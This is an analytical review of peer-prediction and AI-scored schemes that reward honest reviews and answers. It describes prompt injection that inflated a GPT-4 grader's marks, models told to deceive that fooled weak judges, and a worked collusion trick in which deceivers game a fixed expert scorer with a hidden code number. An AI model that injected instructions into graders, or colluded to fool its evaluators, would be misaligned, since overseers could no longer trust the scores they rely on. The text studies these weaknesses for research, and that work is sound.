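A student who reads the homework and agrees with the instructor earns 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 on average. A student who hasn't opened it earns 0.5 on average whatever they write, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. These payments follow the formula in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*. Wu and Hartline's printed formula swaps the 0 and the 0.375, which would pay an average of 0.575 to a student who always said the base case was there.

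Wu and Hartline prove that the scheme is proper if GPT-4 reads perfectly and each student knows either the instructor's view of a point or only how common the mistake is. The scheme rewards agreement with the instructor, who may be wrong. If the instructor overlooks a missing base case, a student who spots it scores 0.375 instead of 0.625.

According to *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, honesty is still the best policy when the list of points is badly chosen, because the rule is proper for whatever points are on the list. Misreading the student's review is more serious. If GPT-4 mistakes agreement for disagreement one time in ten, whatever the wording, an honest review still scores highest on average. But if it always misreads a certain phrase, a student who knows this can score higher by writing the opposite of what they think.

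Wu and Hartline prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't earn more than 0.5 on average, even if GPT-4 misreads the student's review. Whatever the student writes, including text meant to confuse the model, GPT-4 turns it into some set of marks, and no set of marks has a higher average score than that. The proof assumes that these marks don't depend on the instructor's review of that submission. In the implementation, however, the conversation in which GPT-4 reads the student's review also seems to contain the instructor's reviews. A student could try to make the model copy its marks from there, and the theorem wouldn't cover that.

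A simpler method is to give GPT-4 both reviews and ask for a mark out of ten. Wu and Hartline manipulated such a grader by ending student reviews with an instruction to award a 10. Warning GPT-4 about malicious text stopped this, but an instruction to give a slightly higher mark still raised average scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also compared how the two methods ranked students in three university courses. The table shows the rank correlations with the instructor's marks for the written reviews and with students' overall course grades. The scheme's figures are for the version that scores only the two topics with the most points, so easy remarks about typos or length don't count.

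| Course (students) | Scheme and instructor's marks | Direct GPT-4 and instructor's marks | Scheme and course grades | Direct GPT-4 and course grades | Instructor's marks and course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, first class (23) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms, second class (24) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design (12) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

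In all three courses, the scheme's scores correlated more strongly with course grades than the instructor's marks did. But each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 because there were so few students. The version in the table was also the most consistent of four, and the other three had correlations of 0.23 to 0.52 with course grades in the second algorithms class. With GPT-3.5 as the reader, the correlation with the instructor's marks fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two algorithms classes.

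A proper scoring rule may not match people's judgments of what makes a good review. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* therefore starts with marks from an instructor or a model judge and searches for the proper rule that best matches them. That rule gives more weight to the points that counted in those marks, and students still have no reason to misreport.

### Letting a model settle the payments

Della Penna (2024), in *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, proposes that a model read everyone's written reports, decide the answer and set the payments. The proposal is purely theoretical. In its main example, the question is whether two hidden switches are in different positions. Three people each get a clue about the first switch that is right two thirds of the time, and three others get similar clues about the second. A single clue leaves the probability at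 50%, so nobody would have a reason to trade on it in a prediction market. A model that reads all six reports can take the majority view of each switch and compare the two. Della Penna describes the result as highly probable, but it is right only 62% of the time.

If the true answer becomes known later, everyone receives α(K − ε), where ε is the error of the model's forecast and α and K are constants. One person who reports the opposite of their clue lowers the chance of a right answer from 62% to 54%, which also lowers their own payment. If the answer never becomes known, everyone receives β × c, where β is a constant and c is the model's rating of how consistent the reports are with each other.

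Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium in both cases, but the proof assumes much of the conclusion. When the answer never becomes known, it requires the model to detect, with high probability, any false report that conflicts with the others' honest ones. This requirement fails for the switches, because two honest clues about the same switch conflict 44% of the time. People who all told the same invented story would also look consistent. Della Penna acknowledges that the conditions are very strong, because enough people must share each piece of information for even a slightly biased report to stand out.

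### A weak model that scores stronger ones

Qiu and colleagues address a problem that arises when no available judge understands the answers as well as the model that wrote them. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Each takes turns as the *source*, whose answer earns the score, and the *target*, whose answer the scheme tries to predict. A separate model, the *expert*, plays the part of the predictor. If A_s and A_t are the answers of source s and target t, and Pr_j is the probability that expert j gives, the source's score is

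S_s = Σ_t Σ_j [log Pr_j(A_t | A_s) − log Pr_j(A_t)].

For a single pair of answers, this is the mutual-information score from the 2024 benchmark of ICLR reviews. To calculate it, Qiu and colleagues tell the expert that Alice and Bob are students who answer questions independently. They then give it both students' answers to three earlier questions, followed by a new question with Alice's answer. The score is the log probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, minus the log probability it assigns without Alice's answers.

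The main theorem assumes that all the models start from the same probabilities. Under this assumption, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average score. When everyone is honest, the average score is proportional to the mutual information between the participants' private answers. Distorting an answer can reduce this information but cannot increase it.

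For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues gathered 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore it without using any correct answers, they had four copies of Llama answer each question, one of them instructed to deceive, and used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on scores from a model that judged the answers directly, even one with seven billion parameters.

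This shows that a very small expert can separate honest from deceptive answers well enough to train on. It doesn't show how the expert would fare against a model that searches for ways to exploit it, because the model trained only on answers that other copies had already written, not on new answers of its own, and three of the four copies were honest. The same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama, so it seems to restore honesty more than it adds knowledge.

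*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* also trains models on a mutual-information score without using correct answers. It raised the accuracy of three small models by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. But it uses the score in the opposite direction. Each model trains on its own answer, and the update is larger when that answer predicted the group's final answer poorly. This is meant to correct models that disagree with the group, but the loss as written makes their own answers more probable. The gains are therefore not evidence for rewarding predictive answers.

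### Direct judging compared with peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores reveal which participants are deceptive. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The researchers told some participants to give false but extremely convincing answers. For comparison, the experts also acted as judges, marking each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's marks predicted honesty worse than a random guess. A judge too weak to find the errors may have given higher marks to convincing prose.

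Peer prediction improved as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. In this experiment, only the 27-billion-parameter participants paired with the smallest expert had a gap that large. Qiu and colleagues explain the trend with a courtroom analogy. The less a juror can work out alone, the more they rely on witnesses, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more harm. The researchers found the same trend with participants from different model families, and with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

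Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct. The participating models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
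| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. One possible reason is that a capable expert already gives the right answer a high probability, so a correct source hardly improves its prediction. If that probability is 0.9, the source can score at most ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. A mistake that two participants share can raise the probability of an unexpected answer from 0.02 to 0.5, which scores ln(0.5/0.02) ≈ 3.2.

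Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation rose to 0.50 overall, but it was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

One suggested way to choose an expert is to test several on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the scheme needs some ground truth in practice, although its formula uses none. The scores only rank answers within one group of participants, and their absolute values have no meaning. Scoring 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a direct judge to evaluate one participant.

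### An expert that doesn't adapt

The theorem allows participants to adopt a different strategy together, but its proof assumes that the expert notices and reinterprets each answer in light of the new strategy. The experts in the experiments never trained on their own scores, so their weights stayed fixed.

A predictor that doesn't account for coordination can score it too highly, as with stock text in reviews. In the restaurant example, honest diners score 0.066 on average. If they all start saying "high", an expert that has learned this already predicts "high", so everyone scores 0. An expert that keeps its old probabilities still raises the probability of another "high" from 0.5 to 0.68 after seeing one, so everyone scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31, more than four times the honest average.

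The three earlier questions in the prompt offer some protection. If every participant submitted the same stock paragraph each time, it would appear in the examples, and the expert could predict it without the source's answer. The scheme is more vulnerable to text that changes with the question. For example, participants could agree to end each answer with a ten-digit number that they calculate from the question by a secret rule. The expert could copy the number from the source's answer, but without that answer it could do no better than give each digit a probability of about 0.1. This could add up to 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23 to the score without making the answer any more truthful.

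An expert that adapted would still reward the number unless it worked out the rule. The theorem doesn't cover this trick because it assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer, whereas the number is a shared cue, like the first letter of the restaurant's name.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone. They tested groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when there were one or two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three.

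They also asked what a participant would have scored by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the smaller expert, switching lowered the score on average, even when most of the group was deceptive. This supports the claim that a lone deceiver scores worse, but the test involved only a mild form of collusion. The deceivers received the same instructions but wrote their falsehoods separately, without agreeing on what to say, and they had no reason to look for text that the expert would reward.

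### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a score that doesn't reward stock text. They ask a model whether two responses come from the same task. Some pairs do, such as two summaries of one article, and others combine responses to different tasks. The score is

share of matching pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised − 1.

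If everyone submits the same paragraph, the model will label every pair a match. It correctly labels all the matching pairs and none of the mismatched ones, so the score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This applies the idea behind correlated agreement to free text, and it works even if the model has no information about what the participants are doing.

One study tested a score for pairs of responses on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses under about 30 instructions, some asking for responses faithful to the source and others for lazy or deliberately distorted ones. A pair of faithful responses scored higher than a faithful response paired with a bad one 70% to 77% of the time for translations and summaries but only 54% of the time for peer reviews, compared with 50% expected by chance.

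A judge that compared responses without seeing the source often ranked them incorrectly. For one set of news articles, it preferred summaries containing invented conspiracy theories to those written by people. The same-source score barely distinguished the two, at 0.62 for the summaries with conspiracy theories and 0.64 for the human ones. In the peer-review test, low-effort reviews scored 0.89 and faithful ones 0.90.

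Robertson and Koyejo also altered summaries of Reddit posts by changing the case of every fifth letter or adding padding, tags and repeated patterns. The measure fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while a judge that could see the original post scored 54% to 67%. Robertson and Koyejo warn that responses could score higher by including as many details from the source as possible, useful or not, but they didn't test this. They stress that the score measures information shared with peers rather than correctness.

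Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They scored reviews, summaries and answers to questions against reference texts from seven datasets. They made some texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the score fell. In other tests, they rephrased a text, padded it or made its claims more extreme, and checked whether the score rose. The table also shows the rank correlation with human ratings for the four datasets that included them.

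| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings | Damaged texts not penalised (of 37 tests) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, GPT-5 mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Direct judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Mutual information from token probabilities | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same source, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
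| Same source, claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The last method splits each reference into claims and asks a model whether the text supports them. It then subtracts the support for claims from an unrelated reference. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5. When it judged directly, 20 of the 30 manipulations fooled it, so the method's protection against manipulation comes from the question it asks rather than from a better model.

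A method passes a manipulation test if the manipulation doesn't significantly raise its score, so a method whose score responds to very little passes easily. Because the whole-text version failed 15 of the 37 tests with damaged texts, its perfect record against manipulation is less impressive than the claim-by-claim version's. Direct judges agreed best with people on ordinary texts, but they also favored shallow answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote medical answers from weak context, and GPT-5 mini rated them about one standard deviation above the originals. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, although some of those answers may have been better than the originals.

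They also calculate how much a fixed scoring model weakens the guarantee. If its estimates of the shared information are always within ε of the truth, manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε. The estimates must be this accurate for manipulated texts too, which may look nothing like the text that the model handles well. The guarantee also doesn't cover a secret ten-digit number, because it adds shared information that the honest answers didn't contain.

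All 30 manipulation tests changed the text being scored but not the reference, so they resemble a case with one dishonest participant, not a group that coordinates. Xu and colleagues call for tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. An equivalent test of Qiu and colleagues' scheme would train several models repeatedly against the same expert and check their answers against the truth as the scores rise. No one seems to have published such a test, or an independent replication of the original training experiment.
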